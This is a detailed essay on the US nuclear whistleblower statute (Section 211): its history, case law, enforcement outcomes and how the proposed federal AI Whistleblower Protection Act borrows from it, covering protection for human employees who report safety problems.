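# Nuclear whistleblower law (Section 211) as a model for AI whistleblower law

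## The 1978 law for nuclear workers and why Congress rewrote it in 1992

Section 211 of the US Energy Reorganization Act forbids nuclear employers from punishing workers for raising safety concerns. Congress passed it in 1978, rewrote much of it in 1992 and amended it again in 2005. Since 2024, people who want a similar law for workers at AI companies have cited it as a precedent.

Most private employees in the US work "at will", meaning their employer may dismiss them at any time, for any reason or none, unless a contract or statute forbids it. No general federal statute protects private employees who report dangers. Congress has instead protected them one industry or subject at a time. It protected coal miners in 1969 and included similar clauses in the federal clean water and clean air laws before it protected nuclear workers in 1978.

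The nuclear industry was still young. The federal government held a monopoly on nuclear technology until 1954, when Congress let private companies build and run reactors under federal licences, as Justice Blackmun recounted in the Supreme Court's *English v. General Electric Co* (1990). Since 1974 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has issued those licences, and a company that holds one is called a licensee. The nuclear weapons sites are not part of this licensing system. The government owns them, and the Department of Energy (DOE) pays private contractors to run them. Hanford, a huge former plutonium works in Washington State, is the most relevant site here.

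### What Congress enacted in 1978

Congress enacted the protection as section 10 of Public Law 95-601 (1978), an act that mainly dealt with the NRC's budget for the coming year. (Congress numbered the new provision section 210 of the Energy Reorganization Act, which already had a section 210, and corrected this to 211 in 1992.) The provision protected workers who started a proceeding under the nuclear safety statutes, testified in one, or assisted in one "or in any other action to carry out the purposes" of those statutes. Licensees, licence applicants and their contractors could not dismiss workers for these acts or treat them worse in pay or conditions. Lawyers argued over the meaning of the quoted phrase for the next decade.

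A worker had thirty days to complain to the Secretary of Labor. The Secretary then had thirty days to investigate and ninety days from the complaint to issue an order. A worker who won got the job back with back pay and legal costs, and the Secretary could add compensatory damages. Punitive damages were available only if the employer defied the order and the Secretary went to court to enforce it. Workers who deliberately caused a safety violation on their own initiative had no protection.

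Congress gave little official explanation for passing the law in 1978. In the conference report (House of Representatives, 1978), the negotiators wrote two sentences about the section, noting that the Senate bill had such a provision, the House bill had none, and they had adopted the Senate's. The Senate committee explained slightly more. It thought workers and union officials could help make sure that employers obeyed the Atomic Energy Act, and it described the new section as substantially identical to the clauses in the air and water laws.

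The documented origin of the 1978 law is that Congress copied a clause from related statutes while it was passing a budget. Two earlier events may have contributed, but neither appears in the conference report or in the committee passages that courts later relied on, so a causal link is a guess. Karen Silkwood, a technician at Kerr-McGee's plutonium plant in Oklahoma, died in a car crash in November 1974 on her way to meet a reporter about safety there. In February 1976, three General Electric engineers publicly resigned over reactor safety.

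### Complaints that never left the company

The copied clause suited nuclear plants poorly because it described legal proceedings, while a safety complaint at a plant usually starts as a form given to a supervisor. It was therefore unclear whether the law protected a worker who had told only the employer.

The federal courts of appeals, each of which covers a region of the country, disagreed about whether the 1978 law protected workers who raised safety concerns only inside their company. The Ninth Circuit held in *Mackowiak v. University Nuclear Systems, Inc.* (1984) that it did, at least for quality control inspectors. NRC rules require nuclear companies to employ inspectors and give them the independence to find faults. An inspector who reports a bad weld to the company is therefore helping to enforce those rules, and the court reasoned that the law should not let the company fire inspectors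 for doing their jobs too well.

Six months later, the Fifth Circuit reached the opposite conclusion in *Brown & Root, Inc. v. Donovan* (1984). Charles Atchison inspected welds at the Comanche Peak plant in Texas. He reported defects outside his assigned area, and a later inspection confirmed some of them. A manager wrote that Atchison "refuses to limit his scope of responsibility", and the company fired him. The court held that the law did not protect internal complaints like his. The judges reasoned that "any other action", coming after a list of proceedings, most naturally means something like a proceeding. The conference negotiators had described the section as covering "administrative or legal proceedings". A year before passing the nuclear law, Congress had also expressly protected complaints to the mine operator in the mine safety law, so it knew how to protect internal complaints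 when it wanted to. The judges also worried that if an inspector's report counted, so would an engineer's objection to a design and, eventually, any employee's disagreement with a manager about anything related to safety.

The third court, the Tenth Circuit, sided with the inspectors in *Kansas Gas & Electric Company v. Brock* (1985). James Wells had filed safety reports at the Wolf Creek plant in Kansas. After one of them, his managers gave him 48 hours to document his qualifications and fired him when he could not, although they had kept other employees whose backgrounds they had also failed to verify. The judges had a good reply to the Fifth Circuit on the mine law. Congress had modelled the nuclear section on the older mine law, which courts had already read to cover a miner's warning to a foreman, and the committee behind the 1977 change had written that it wanted to preserve those rulings.

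The Fifth Circuit arguably had the better reading of the statute's text, but its result was perverse as safety policy, because the law protected workers who went straight to the government but not those who told their boss first. The judges conceded that their ruling might deprive the government of some information, but thought the effect remote. Even the rulings that favored workers left doubt about whether the law covered people who weren't inspectors. In *Nunn v. Duke Power* (1987), a Department of Labor case, the administrative law judge (an official who hears cases inside an agency) distinguished the earlier decisions because they concerned inspectors, while Nunn was a welder.

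Congress settled the matter in 1992 by protecting any employee who "notified his employer of an alleged violation" of the nuclear statutes, whatever the employee's job. The Department of Labor's *Legislative History of the Energy Reorganization Act, 42 U.S.C. § 5851* (1992), prepared by staff of the department's judges, treats this change as a rejection of the Fifth Circuit's position. The amendments also protect workers who refuse to take part in something the nuclear statutes make unlawful, provided they have told the employer what is illegal about it. The 1978 text had not mentioned refusals. A further amendment covers testimony before Congress and in any federal or state proceeding about the nuclear statutes.

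None of this helped people with older claims. A worker named Macktal filed a claim in the 1980s against Brown & Root, Atchison's former employer. According to the Fifth Circuit (1999), the hearing on the merits did not take place until February 1996, more than a decade after the claim, and the judge still refused to treat Macktal's internal complaints as protected.

### The weapons sites

The 1978 text named NRC licensees, applicants and their contractors. It did not mention DOE's contractors, and in 1991 the Fourth Circuit held that Congress had meant to leave them out.

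Ed Bricker, a process operator at Hanford, reported hazards at its Plutonium Finishing Plant, first to supervisors and later to members of Congress and the press. The Seattle Times' *The Plot To Get Ed Bricker* (1990) drew on internal memos to describe a security operation titled "Special Item - Mole", which was expressly meant to isolate and discredit him and arrange his "timely termination". A Labor Department investigator, acting under the Department of Energy's internal order on workplace safety, concluded that the contractors had retaliated.

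Bricker had no claim under Section 211, so he sued for violation of his constitutional rights and lost. Courts can sometimes create a remedy for such violations where Congress has overlooked the problem. In *Bricker v. Rockwell Hanford Operations* (1991), Judge McDonald of the Eastern District of Washington found that Congress's failure to cover DOE's sites was "deliberate inaction", because members had introduced bills to cover them in 1986, 1988, 1989 and 1990, and all had failed. He also cited a 1990 Senate report about James Simpkin, another Hanford worker, who had testified to a House committee about safety at the site. The contractor harassed Simpkin until he left. DOE later admitted publicly that he was an excellent employee and that it had failed to protect him.

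Congress amended the law thirteen months after the ruling. The amendment extended the definition of "employer" to DOE contractors and subcontractors that the department indemnifies against the cost of a nuclear accident, but not to contractors in the Navy's reactor programme. Ron Wyden, then a representative from Oregon, cited the ruling when he spoke for the amendment. In its report on the bill, the House of Representatives (1992) cited recent accounts suggesting that harassment was still "all too common" at weapons sites such as Hanford, Oak Ridge and Rocky Flats, and at licensed plants such as Millstone in Connecticut. The lawmakers treated workers' freedom to speak to employers, as much as to regulators, as a key part of nuclear safety, which is a larger claim for the section than any in the 1978 conference report.

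The change did not help Bricker because it applied only to claims filed on or after 24 October 1992. In *Bricker v. Rockwell International Corporation* (1993), the Ninth Circuit treated this cut-off as further evidence that Congress's omissions were deliberate.

### Thirty days to file, five years to wait

Other workers had a good claim under the law but lost it because they missed the filing deadline. Vera English was a laboratory technician at General Electric's nuclear fuel plant in North Carolina. She complained to managers and to the NRC that co-workers were leaving radioactive spills. When nothing changed, she left one contaminated table uncleaned, marked the spots with red tape, and showed her supervisor a few days later that they were still there. The company charged her with knowingly failing to clean up contamination. On 30 April 1984 it told her that she would lose her job unless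 she found a post within 90 days in a part of the plant where she would not be exposed to nuclear materials. On 15 May it told her it had made a final decision to uphold the disciplinary action. She found no other post, and her employment ended on 30 July.

English filed her complaint in August. An administrative law judge found that General Electric had broken the law, but the Secretary dismissed the case as too late because the thirty-day limit ran from the notice in May. The deadline had passed about six weeks before she was out of work. In 1990 the Supreme Court let her sue under state law for emotional distress, a different and harder kind of case. The House had wanted to extend the limit to a year, but the 1992 amendments raised it to 180 days, which would have made her complaint timely.

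Detroit Edison demoted Carolyn Larry after she reported alleged security violations to the NRC. She filed her complaint on time, and an administrative law judge ruled for her in October 1986. The Secretary did not order relief until June 1991, nearly five years later, although the statute allowed ninety days for the whole process. Representative William Ford of Michigan used the case of Larry, his constituent, to explain the remedy for such delays. Since 1992, once a judge has held a hearing and recommended a decision for the worker, the Secretary must issue a preliminary order for reinstatement and back pay, so the worker can be back on the payroll even if the final order takes just as long. Only compensatory damages have to wait for the final order.

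The House bill would also have let a worker start over in federal court if the Labor Department missed a 120-day deadline. The final act left this out, and Congress did not return to the idea until 2005.

### The two burdens of proof

The last big change, which affects more cases than any of the others, concerned what each side must prove. Employers rarely admit to retaliation, and they often have more than one motive. For example, a company might fire a worker who reported a cracked pipe but was also late three times in a month.

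The 1978 law had no rule for cases where an employer had both legal and illegal motives, so the Labor Department borrowed one from *Mt. Healthy City School District v. Doyle*, a 1977 Supreme Court decision about a teacher who lost his job after criticising school policy in public. Under this test, the employee must first show that the protected activity was a "motivating factor" in the decision. The employer must then show that it would have made the same decision anyway. Both sides must prove their part by a "preponderance of the evidence", which means more likely than not. The Supreme Court has defended shifting the burden to the employer as fair, because the employer created the problem by acting on an illegal motive and should bear the risk that nobody can separate that motive from the legal ones.

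A case could end at the first step. The Department of Labor's *USDOL/OALJ Nuclear and Environmental Whistleblower Digest* includes a 1991 decision about an employee whom Westinghouse dismissed for assaulting a co-worker. Westinghouse only had to put forward a legitimate reason for the dismissal, without proving that the assault took place. The employee then had to prove that retaliation was also a motive.

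Congress changed both steps in 1992. The employee now has to show that the protected activity was a "contributing factor", meaning that it played some part in the decision, even if it was not the main reason. The employer has to prove its side by "clear and convincing evidence", a standard between "more likely than not" and the criminal court's "beyond reasonable doubt". Courts put no number on this standard, but it requires the fact to be highly probable. Congress had already written the same pair of tests into a 1989 law for federal employees. The Department of Energy also uses them in a separate complaint programme for its contractors' workers. Its decision on a Hanford complaint (Department of Energy, 2025) explains that the employee still has to prove the contributing factor only by a preponderance of the evidence, which is the "more likely than not" standard.

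Ford told the House that the aim was to replace *Mt. Healthy* and give whistleblowers more protection. In return, employers got an early screening meant to weed out frivolous complaints, and they kept a complete defence. A year earlier, Congress had changed the main employment discrimination statute. Under that change, an employer that acts partly from a forbidden motive breaks the law, and can owe the worker's legal fees, even if it would have made the same decision anyway. By contrast, a nuclear employer that meets its burden of proving it would have made the same decision owes nothing. The Department of Labor staff called this a middle ground.

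The second change probably matters more. "Motivating" and "contributing" are close in meaning, since neither requires the worker to show that retaliation was the only or even the main reason. "More likely than not" and "highly probable" are much further apart. The dismissal of Robert Mackowiak, whose case led to the Ninth Circuit's ruling on internal complaints, shows how an employer's evidence can meet the lower standard but not the higher one.

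Mackowiak inspected welds for a subcontractor at a plant under construction in Richland, Washington. In September 1981 he met NRC inspectors at his home and described quality problems. In October, on the day NRC investigators presented their concerns to the company, his managers moved him to another shift and gave him a written warning about his "negative and mistrustful attitude". In December he filed a query about possibly falsified records, which the NRC later treated as an open violation. In January he shut down a tool store without authority because its attendant was missing. Then the main contractor ordered layoffs of about eight percent. The union agreement gave senior staff priority only over junior staff of roughly equal ability and efficiency. The company ranked Mackowiak below newer inspectors because of his attitude, though it agreed that he was technically excellent.

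The Secretary found that his safety complaints were a motivating factor in his dismissal, but that the company would have dismissed him anyway. The Ninth Circuit sent the case back because nobody had separated the parts of his "attitude" that the law protected, such as the query about the records, from those it probably did not, such as the tool store incident and his friction with colleagues.

Suppose a judge concludes after that sorting that there is a 60 percent chance, to invent a figure, that the unprotected friction alone would have put Mackowiak on the layoff list. Under *Mt. Healthy* he gets nothing, because the company has shown that the layoff was more likely than not to have happened anyway. Under the 1992 test, 60 percent is well short of highly probable, so the company's defence fails and the Secretary must order it to reinstate him with back pay. To win, the company would need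 stronger evidence, such as proof that it had laid off equally difficult inspectors who had never complained about safety.

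## How a nuclear worker's claim proceeds and how the law has performed

In 1992, Congress wrote the tests that determine who should win a retaliation case, but it has often taken workers years to get a decision.

### From complaint to order

In a hypothetical case, an engineer at a nuclear power plant tells her supervisor that someone falsified the inspection record for a weld. The company that runs the plant dismisses her on 20 April. She has 180 days, until 17 October, to complain to the Labor Department. OSHA's *Whistleblower Protection for Nuclear Industry Workers* confirms that the period still starts when the employer notifies the worker. Vera English lost her claim under this rule. If the company had told the engineer on 6 April that she would lose her job on the 20th, her deadline would be 3 October.

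The engineer files a complaint on 1 June with the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the Labor Department agency that investigates retaliation under more than twenty federal laws. A phone call is enough to file. OSHA must tell the company, the NRC and DOE about the complaint.

An investigator first checks whether the complaint describes a possible violation. According to OSHA's *Investigator's Desk Aid to the Energy Reorganization Act (ERA) Whistleblower Protection Provision*, the engineer has to allege that she did something the law protects, that the company knew or suspected it and then treated her worse, and that the circumstances suggest a link between the two. She must have believed that the inspection record was false, and her belief must have been reasonable for someone with her training, but she does not have to prove that it was correct. A machinist at Flowserve,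 which makes parts for nuclear plants, complained to colleagues that some parts were defective. Tests showed they were not, but OSHA still lists his complaint as an example of protected activity. By contrast, a janitor who refuses to enter part of a plant and will only say "it just isn't safe" probably has no protection, because the employer cannot investigate a complaint that vague.

If the engineer's complaint doesn't meet the requirements, OSHA dismisses it, though she can still ask for a hearing. The company can also prevent an investigation by showing, with clear and convincing evidence, that it would have fired her anyway.

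Otherwise OSHA asks the company for its side and investigates. Under the statute, reproduced in OSHA's *Energy Reorganization Act (ERA)*, the investigation should end within thirty days, by 1 July. The Secretary of Labor should issue an order within ninety days, by 30 August, a period meant to include time for a public hearing.

If OSHA finds reasonable cause to believe that the engineer's report contributed to her dismissal, and the company has not met its own burden of proof, OSHA can order the company to reinstate her with back pay, compensate her for other harm and pay her legal costs. The company then has thirty days to object, and an objection suspends the whole order, including reinstatement. She then has to win again before an administrative law judge to get the early reinstatement that Congress added in 1992.

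The hearing starts from scratch, and the evidence the engineer gave OSHA does not automatically become part of the record. Each side can demand documents from the other. OSHA usually takes no part, so the engineer or her lawyer has to prove the case without the agency that found in her favour. Whoever loses can appeal to the department's Administrative Review Board, which may decline the case. The Secretary can review the board's decision, and the loser has sixty days from the final order to go to a federal court of appeals.

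### Years instead of ninety days

The docket numbers in OSHA's desk aid show roughly how long contested cases take. The judges' office docketed *Gutierrez v. Regents of the University of California*, about a worker who gave safety information to the news media, in 1998, and the board decided it in November 2002. *Tipton v. Indiana Michigan Power*, about a worker who complained about having to work longer hours than the NRC allows, ran from 2002 to September 2006. Neither period includes the earlier OSHA investigation. These cases took about sixteen times as long as the statute allows for the whole process, though the cases OSHA chose to cite may be slower than most.

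OSHA's investigations have also been slow. Bloomberg Law found from agency data that complaints across all the whistleblower laws OSHA enforces had risen over five years while the number of investigators had fallen, so workers waited longer for decisions.

In 2005 Congress gave workers the right to take a delayed case to a federal district court, which considers it afresh. A worker can do this if the department has not issued a final decision within a year of her complaint and she has not caused the delay in bad faith. The engineer could do so from 1 June of the following year.

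The new right puts some pressure on the department, but it does little for someone who needs a salary now. The engineer would have waited a year and would then have to sue, probably at greater expense. OSHA recorded only 23 nuclear complaints that went to court this way between October 2010 and September 2023. Its figures probably count only complaints that OSHA was still handling. If so, each of those 23 investigations had lasted more than a year, although they are supposed to take thirty days.

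### Who deals with the weld

The Labor Department decides whether the company wronged the engineer. Plant safety is the NRC's responsibility, so a Labor Department order to rehire her would not require the company to repair the weld.

Under subsection (j) of the statute, the NRC and DOE may not delay action on a substantial safety hazard because a worker has filed a retaliation complaint or because the Labor Department is investigating the complaint. If the Labor Department finds that the company did not retaliate, they may not consider that finding when they decide whether the hazard exists. This is sensible, because the engineer could lose her claim for reasons unrelated to the weld. For example, the manager who dismissed her might never have heard of her report, but the inspection record would still be false.

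The NRC can also punish the company for the dismissal itself. Its rule for reactor operators, 10 CFR 50.7, forbids retaliation, and matching rules cover other licences. One of these, eCFR's *Employee protection*, applies to companies seeking newer kinds of reactor licence or approval for a standard design, and to their contractors. The NRC can fine a company, suspend or revoke its licence, or refer the case to federal prosecutors. The maximum fine in 2026 is $372,240 per violation per day, according to PRIA's *Nuclear Regulator Freezes Fines Despite Inflation in 2026*.

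The NRC cannot give the engineer her job back or pay her anything. If she complains only to the NRC, the company might pay a large fine while she gets nothing, and her 180 days to file with the Labor Department would keep running.

Before the NRC investigates retaliation, it may offer both sides mediation. The NRC's *Allegation Program Annual Trends Report Calendar Year 2024* records 18 such offers that year, eight of which led to an agreement to mediate. Historically, about half of mediated cases have settled. When a case settles, the NRC drops its investigation and any penalty for the retaliation. That suits a worker who would rather have money and a reference than a ruling, but it lets a company pay to avoid an official finding that it punished someone for raising a safety concern.

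### Few official wins

OSHA's *Whistleblower Docketed Cases Received* and later tables from OSHA cover October 2007 to September 2023. Over those sixteen years OSHA closed the complaints of 630 nuclear workers. Adding up the yearly figures gives these outcomes:

| Outcome at OSHA | Nuclear workers | Share of nuclear workers | Share under all OSHA whistleblower laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSHA found for the worker | 13 | 2.1% | 1.5% |
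| Settled | 145 | 23.0% | 23.7% |
| Dismissed | 366 | 58.1% | 55.0% |
| Worker went to federal court | 23 | 3.7% | 1.8% |
| Worker withdrew | 83 | 13.2% | 18.0% |

OSHA last found in favour of nuclear workers in fiscal 2019 (US fiscal years end on 30 September). Over the next four years, it closed 71 complaints and found for none of the workers.

These figures make the law look weaker than it is. They cover only OSHA's stage, so they leave out workers who lost there and later won before a judge. Settlements outnumber findings for the worker by eleven to one, and a company may settle because it expects to lose. The tables don't show what the settlements were worth, though, and some companies will have paid a small sum to end a weak case. A fair reading is that about a quarter of nuclear workers who complain get something at this stage and most get nothing.

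Nuclear workers do about as well at OSHA as workers in other industries, even though nuclear workers have a specialist safety regulator and many of the others have to meet harder tests of proof. This suggests that the 1992 reforms did not make it easy for nuclear workers to win at OSHA. It doesn't prove that the reforms made no difference, because the mix of complaints differs between industries.

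The number of nuclear complaints that OSHA accepts for investigation has fallen sharply, from 64 in fiscal 2013 to 31 in 2018 and 13 in 2023. These figures exclude complaints that OSHA screened out. National Law Review's *OSHA Sets Record Whistleblower Investigations* noted that the agency did not disclose how many complaints it had screened out in 2014. It cited a Bloomberg BNA study in which only 41 percent of cases filed under OSHA's general workplace safety law from 2011 to 2013 had passed the first screening.

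The fall in complaints could mean that employers have learned not to retaliate, that workers have learned that complaints rarely succeed, or that workers no longer report hazards. The figures leave out both an engineer who notices the false weld record and says nothing and one who reports it and is thanked. So we can't tell from the complaint figures whether the law achieves its main purpose, which is to get people to speak up.

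### What inspectors found at Saint Lucie

The NRC's figures come closer to answering that question, because the agency also collects safety concerns from people who have suffered no retaliation. It received 261 allegations of all kinds in 2024, near the top of the range for the previous five years. It confirmed 18 percent of the reactor allegations it closed that year.

Retaliation complaints have fared worse. Only 41 percent of those from reactor sites in 2024 contained enough information to suggest that retaliation might have happened. By the end of April 2025, the NRC had not confirmed any retaliation complaint from 2024, though most of those that warranted investigation were still open. Of the complaints that had passed that initial test and were closed, 83 percent ended because the worker withdrew after the NRC offered mediation or an investigation.

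Workers can be discouraged from raising safety concerns even where no retaliation has been proven, as at the Saint Lucie nuclear plant in Florida. In 2024 the NRC received 20 allegations from people at the site, up from four the year before. Ten of the concerns they raised were about a "chilling effect", the NRC's term for a belief among workers that the company discourages raising safety concerns, and six were about retaliation. An NRC team interviewed about 75 people in the operations department, which runs the reactors. It concluded that senior managers' behaviour had left most operators unwilling to raise nuclear safety concerns through their chain of command.

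The NRC nevertheless closed all six retaliation complaints without confirming any. A third of the workers had decided not to pursue theirs. The NRC's *Reactor Discrimination Allegations by CY Received* lists the plants whose retaliation complaints passed the initial test. Saint Lucie is not on it, so apparently none of the six passed.

Section 211 helps workers whose employers have punished them for speaking up, so it doesn't apply when operators keep quiet. A retaliation claim could therefore never have uncovered the problem at Saint Lucie. The NRC found it because it could send people into the plant to interview most of a department. By March 2025, a follow-up inspection had found no new problems with the plant's safety culture.

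### The weapons sites after 1992

The 1992 amendments gave contractors' employees at Hanford and the other weapons sites the claim that Ed Bricker had lacked, but DOE was still not keen to punish the contractors. The Washington Examiner's *Senators decry Energy Department 'war on whistleblowers'* reported that senators had asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, to investigate retaliation at Hanford. GAO widened the inquiry to other sites, according to the same article.

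GAO's *Department of Energy* (2016) drew on 87 files from DOE's whistleblower programme, which runs alongside Section 211, and on interviews at ten of the department's largest sites. DOE had issued two violation notices for retaliation in twenty years. In 2013 it decided that it lacked the power to enforce a key part of its policy against retaliation over nuclear safety, although it had enforced that part before.

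The auditors also found that workers struggled to use DOE's programme without a lawyer. DOE dismissed one complaint as too vague. When the worker supplied details on appeal, DOE rejected them as a new version of events. The Center for Public Integrity's *Nuclear weapons contractors repeatedly stifle whistleblowers, auditors say* reports that some workers went to DOE because they feared their managers, but DOE sent their concerns back to the contractor.

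Many contractors had surveyed their own staff about whether they felt free to speak, and GAO found that these surveys often made the sites look more open than they were. In some surveys, only about 5 percent of staff replied. Contractor officials attributed the low response partly to worries about anonymity. The most fearful workers are probably among the least likely to respond.

Sandra Black ran the employee concerns programme for Savannah River Nuclear Solutions, the contractor at a weapons site in South Carolina. According to POGO's *GAO Report Confirms DOE Has Failed to Protect Whistleblowers*, she alleged that the company retaliated against her for cooperating with GAO's auditors. GAO's findings include the case of a contractor employee who lost her job, allegedly for that reason. If Black's allegation is true, the company punished the person it had appointed to hear workers' concerns,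 which would have given her colleagues good reason not to raise their own.

DOE has since carried out four of GAO's six recommendations. In January 2017 it changed its rules to clarify that it can fine contractors for retaliation over nuclear safety, and its enforcement staff now check Section 211 complaints every quarter for cases to pursue. GAO also recommended that an independent body regularly measure, with safeguards for anonymity, whether contractor employees are willing to raise concerns. Of the six recommendations, this one would reveal the most about workers who stay silent, but it is still open. Nearly a decade after making it, GAO rated DOE's progress as partial.

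### The regulators' own staff

The 2005 amendments also added the NRC and DOE to the list of employers that may not retaliate. In practice, an NRC inspector whose managers punish her for pressing a safety concern has no claim under Section 211, even though the statute's text gives her the same claim as the engineer.

The obstacle is sovereign immunity, the rule that people can bring claims against the federal government only where Congress has clearly consented. Congress changed the definition of "employer" in 2005, but the statute's remedy provision still requires the Secretary to order "the person" who broke the law to reinstate the worker. Courts normally presume that "person" in a statute does not include the federal government. OSHA's desk aid cites the Fourth Circuit's 2021 decision in *Peck v. Department of Labor* on this point and requires investigators to dismiss complaints against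 the NRC or DOE. Investigators can refer the worker to the agency's inspector general or to the Office of Special Counsel, which handles federal employees' complaints.

Staff of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal corporation that runs nuclear plants, can use Section 211 because the law that created the authority allows people to sue it. But Congress barred two other federal agencies from retaliating without giving their staff a way to enforce the ban. A clear sentence waiving the agencies' immunity from lawsuits would have avoided this problem.

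### The NRC's overhaul in 2025 and 2026

In 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to rewrite its regulations so that reactors could be built faster. By September 2026 the agency had proposed nearly all the new rules the order requires, according to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *NIA Statement on Eight Nuclear Regulatory Commission Proposed Rules*. The order cannot change Section 211, since only Congress can amend a statute. The NRC's own rules against retaliation are easier to change, but in August 2026 they were still in the eCFR, the government's online code of regulations.

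The NRC has made smaller changes to how it enforces those rules. It revised its general enforcement policy in February 2026 and clarified in July when its staff should consider a fine for retaliation (NRC, *Enforcement Manual Change Notice*, 2026).

The results have also become harder to check. The NRC opened 23 retaliation investigations in fiscal 2025, up from 11 in 2021, according to its *Office of Investigations Annual Report Fiscal Year 2025*. The law firm Morgan Lewis calculated in *NRC Investigations Are on the Rise* (2026) that the NRC averaged 40 a year in the four years before the pandemic. Earlier annual reports gave the number of investigations that had confirmed wrongdoing, but Morgan Lewis noticed that the 2025 report left it out, so readers can't tell from the report how often the NRC found retaliation.

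## What the AI bills of 2024 to 2026 take from nuclear whistleblower law

In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They complained that confidentiality agreements stopped them from speaking, and that whistleblower laws didn't help because those laws protect reports of illegal acts (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, 2026). The signatories wrote that "many of the risks we are concerned about are not yet regulated".

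The NRC regulates nuclear plants in such detail that a serious hazard usually violates some rule, so a law that protects reports of violations covers most of what a nuclear worker would want to report.

The signatories asked AI companies for voluntary promises. The first federal bill followed in May 2025, when Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, and five cosponsors from both parties introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) as S. 1792. The House version is H.R. 3460.

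### Citing the nuclear law and copying it

Supporters of the AI Whistleblower Protection Act soon cited the nuclear law. Sophie Luskin's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* puts it first in a list of laws that protect whistleblowers in one sector, ahead of those for federal employees (1989), airlines (2000) and Wall Street (2010). The National Whistleblower Center, an advocacy group, and the law firm Kohn, Kohn and Colapinto also list it as an industry-specific precedent.

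A list like this supports the point that a law for AI workers would not be unusual, but it isn't evidence that the nuclear law worked or that anyone used its text. *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026), a detailed critique of the bill, takes its precedents from state law and from the laws for federal employees, federal contractors, finance and mining. It doesn't mention the nuclear law.

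S. 1792 sends complaints to the Labor Department under 49 U.S.C. 42121(b), "including the legal burdens of proof". Congress wrote that procedure for airline workers in 2000 (AIR21). The bill doesn't mention Section 211, but AIR21's burdens of proof come from it.

AIR21 and the 1992 nuclear amendments contain the same four rules in the same order, two for screening complaints before an investigation and two for the burdens of proof. The 1989 law for federal employees has versions of the burdens but not the screening rules. It also uses the term "personnel action", while the 1992 amendments and AIR21 both use "unfavorable personnel action". The two burdens therefore originated in the law for federal employees, but judging by the wording, whoever drafted AIR21 almost certainly worked from the nuclear text.

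Most of the rest of S. 1792 resembles financial law. Its list of people inside the company a worker may report to and its 180-day wait before a lawsuit match the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after the Enron fraud. Its double back pay and time limits for lawsuits match the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. The test for deciding who wins is the main part that comes from Section 211, and it comes by way of aviation law.

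The Supreme Court interpreted this test in *Murray v. UBS* (2024). Trevor Murray, who wrote research on mortgage securities for the bank UBS, told his supervisor that the trading desk was pressing him to skew his reports. UBS dismissed him, and he sued under Sarbanes-Oxley, which also borrows AIR21's burdens of proof. An appeals court threw out a jury verdict in his favor because the jury did not have to find that UBS acted with retaliatory intent. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed, holding that a worker has to prove that the report contributed to the dismissal, but not that the employer felt any hostility about it.

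An AI engineer suing under S. 1792 would benefit from the same reading. If her manager liked her but dismissed her because her report had upset an important client, her claim could still succeed. In 2025, however, the appeals court ordered a new trial in Murray's case because the judge had told jurors that a contributing factor was anything that "tended to affect" the decision in any way, which the court thought too loose.

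### Where the two texts differ

| | Section 211 | S. 1792 |
|---|---|---|
| What a worker may report | Alleged violations of the nuclear safety statutes | AI-related violations of federal law; failures to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger; security lapses that could let someone steal leading AI technology |
| To whom | The employer; the NRC and other bodies holding proceedings; Congress | A supervisor or colleague with power to act; regulators and law enforcement; Congress |
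| Who has protection | Employees of licensees, applicants, their contractors and most DOE nuclear contractors | Current and former employees and independent contractors of almost any business |
| Refusal to break the law | Protected if the worker has told the employer what is illegal | No provision |
| Deadline for the first complaint | 180 days | 90 days, through AIR21 |
| Reinstatement if the employer contests OSHA's order | Suspended | Takes effect, through AIR21 |
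| Access to federal court | After a year without a final decision | After 180 days without a final decision, with a right to a jury |
| Back pay | The amount lost | Twice the amount lost, with interest |
| Waiver by contract | No provision in the statute; NRC rules forbid terms that restrict safety reports | Void, including agreements to arbitrate first |
| Workplace notices | Employers must post the law | No provision |

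The bill covers far more employers than the nuclear law does. It defines an employer as anyone engaged in commerce who pays people for work, so a hospital employee who reports dangerous use of a diagnostic system could have a claim against the hospital. The definition of an "artificial system" excludes common products that contain AI, such as word processors and map navigation.

S. 1792 would protect fewer kinds of conduct than Section 211, however. Since 1992, Section 211 has expressly protected nuclear technicians who refuse to sign false inspection records. Under S. 1792, an AI engineer who refused to sign a false test report would have no express protection unless she also reported the problem. Gitau and colleagues want Congress to add express protection for such refusals.

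They also object that the bill's provision on contracts takes effect too late. It makes a gag clause unenforceable against someone who has already reported, but it lets the company keep the clause in the contract, where it will still frighten employees who don't know their rights. They propose banning such clauses outright and cite a rule of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets. They could also have cited the NRC's 10 CFR 50.7, which bars employment agreements and settlements that would discourage nuclear workers from raising safety concerns. That ban is in a regulation rather than in Section 211, so someone who copied only the statute would miss it.

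### The dismissal of 20 April under the AI bill

Suppose the engineer in the earlier example works for an AI company. She tells her supervisor that someone falsified the results of a safety test on a new model, and the company dismisses her on 20 April.

She would have until 17 October to complain to the Labor Department under Section 211, but only until 19 July under S. 1792, because the bill sets no deadline of its own for the first complaint and AIR21's ninety days apply. The six-year limit in S. 1792 covers only lawsuits, and she can't sue unless she has first complained to the department and waited 180 days. If she complained in September, the department could dismiss her case as too late, as it did with Vera English's. If it hadn't ruled on her late complaint after 180 days, she might try to sue, but the company would argue that she had never filed a valid one.

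The bill's time limits for lawsuits are unclear. It bars a suit filed more than six years after the retaliation "or" more than three years after the worker learned the important facts, with an absolute limit of ten years. Gitau and colleagues take the deadline to be the later of the first two dates. The bill doesn't say this, and read literally, it bars a suit once either date has passed. But the ten-year limit would then never apply, so a court might well adopt their reading. A worker who has missed the ninety-day deadline is unlikely to benefit from either reading.

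The bill offers the engineer better protection than the nuclear law does. If she complains on 1 June, as before, OSHA has sixty days to investigate, until 31 July. If it finds for her and orders the company to take her back, the order takes effect even if the company objects, whereas under Section 211 an objection would suspend it. The order may still be hard to enforce, since a federal appeals court declined in 2006 to enforce a similar one under Sarbanes-Oxley.

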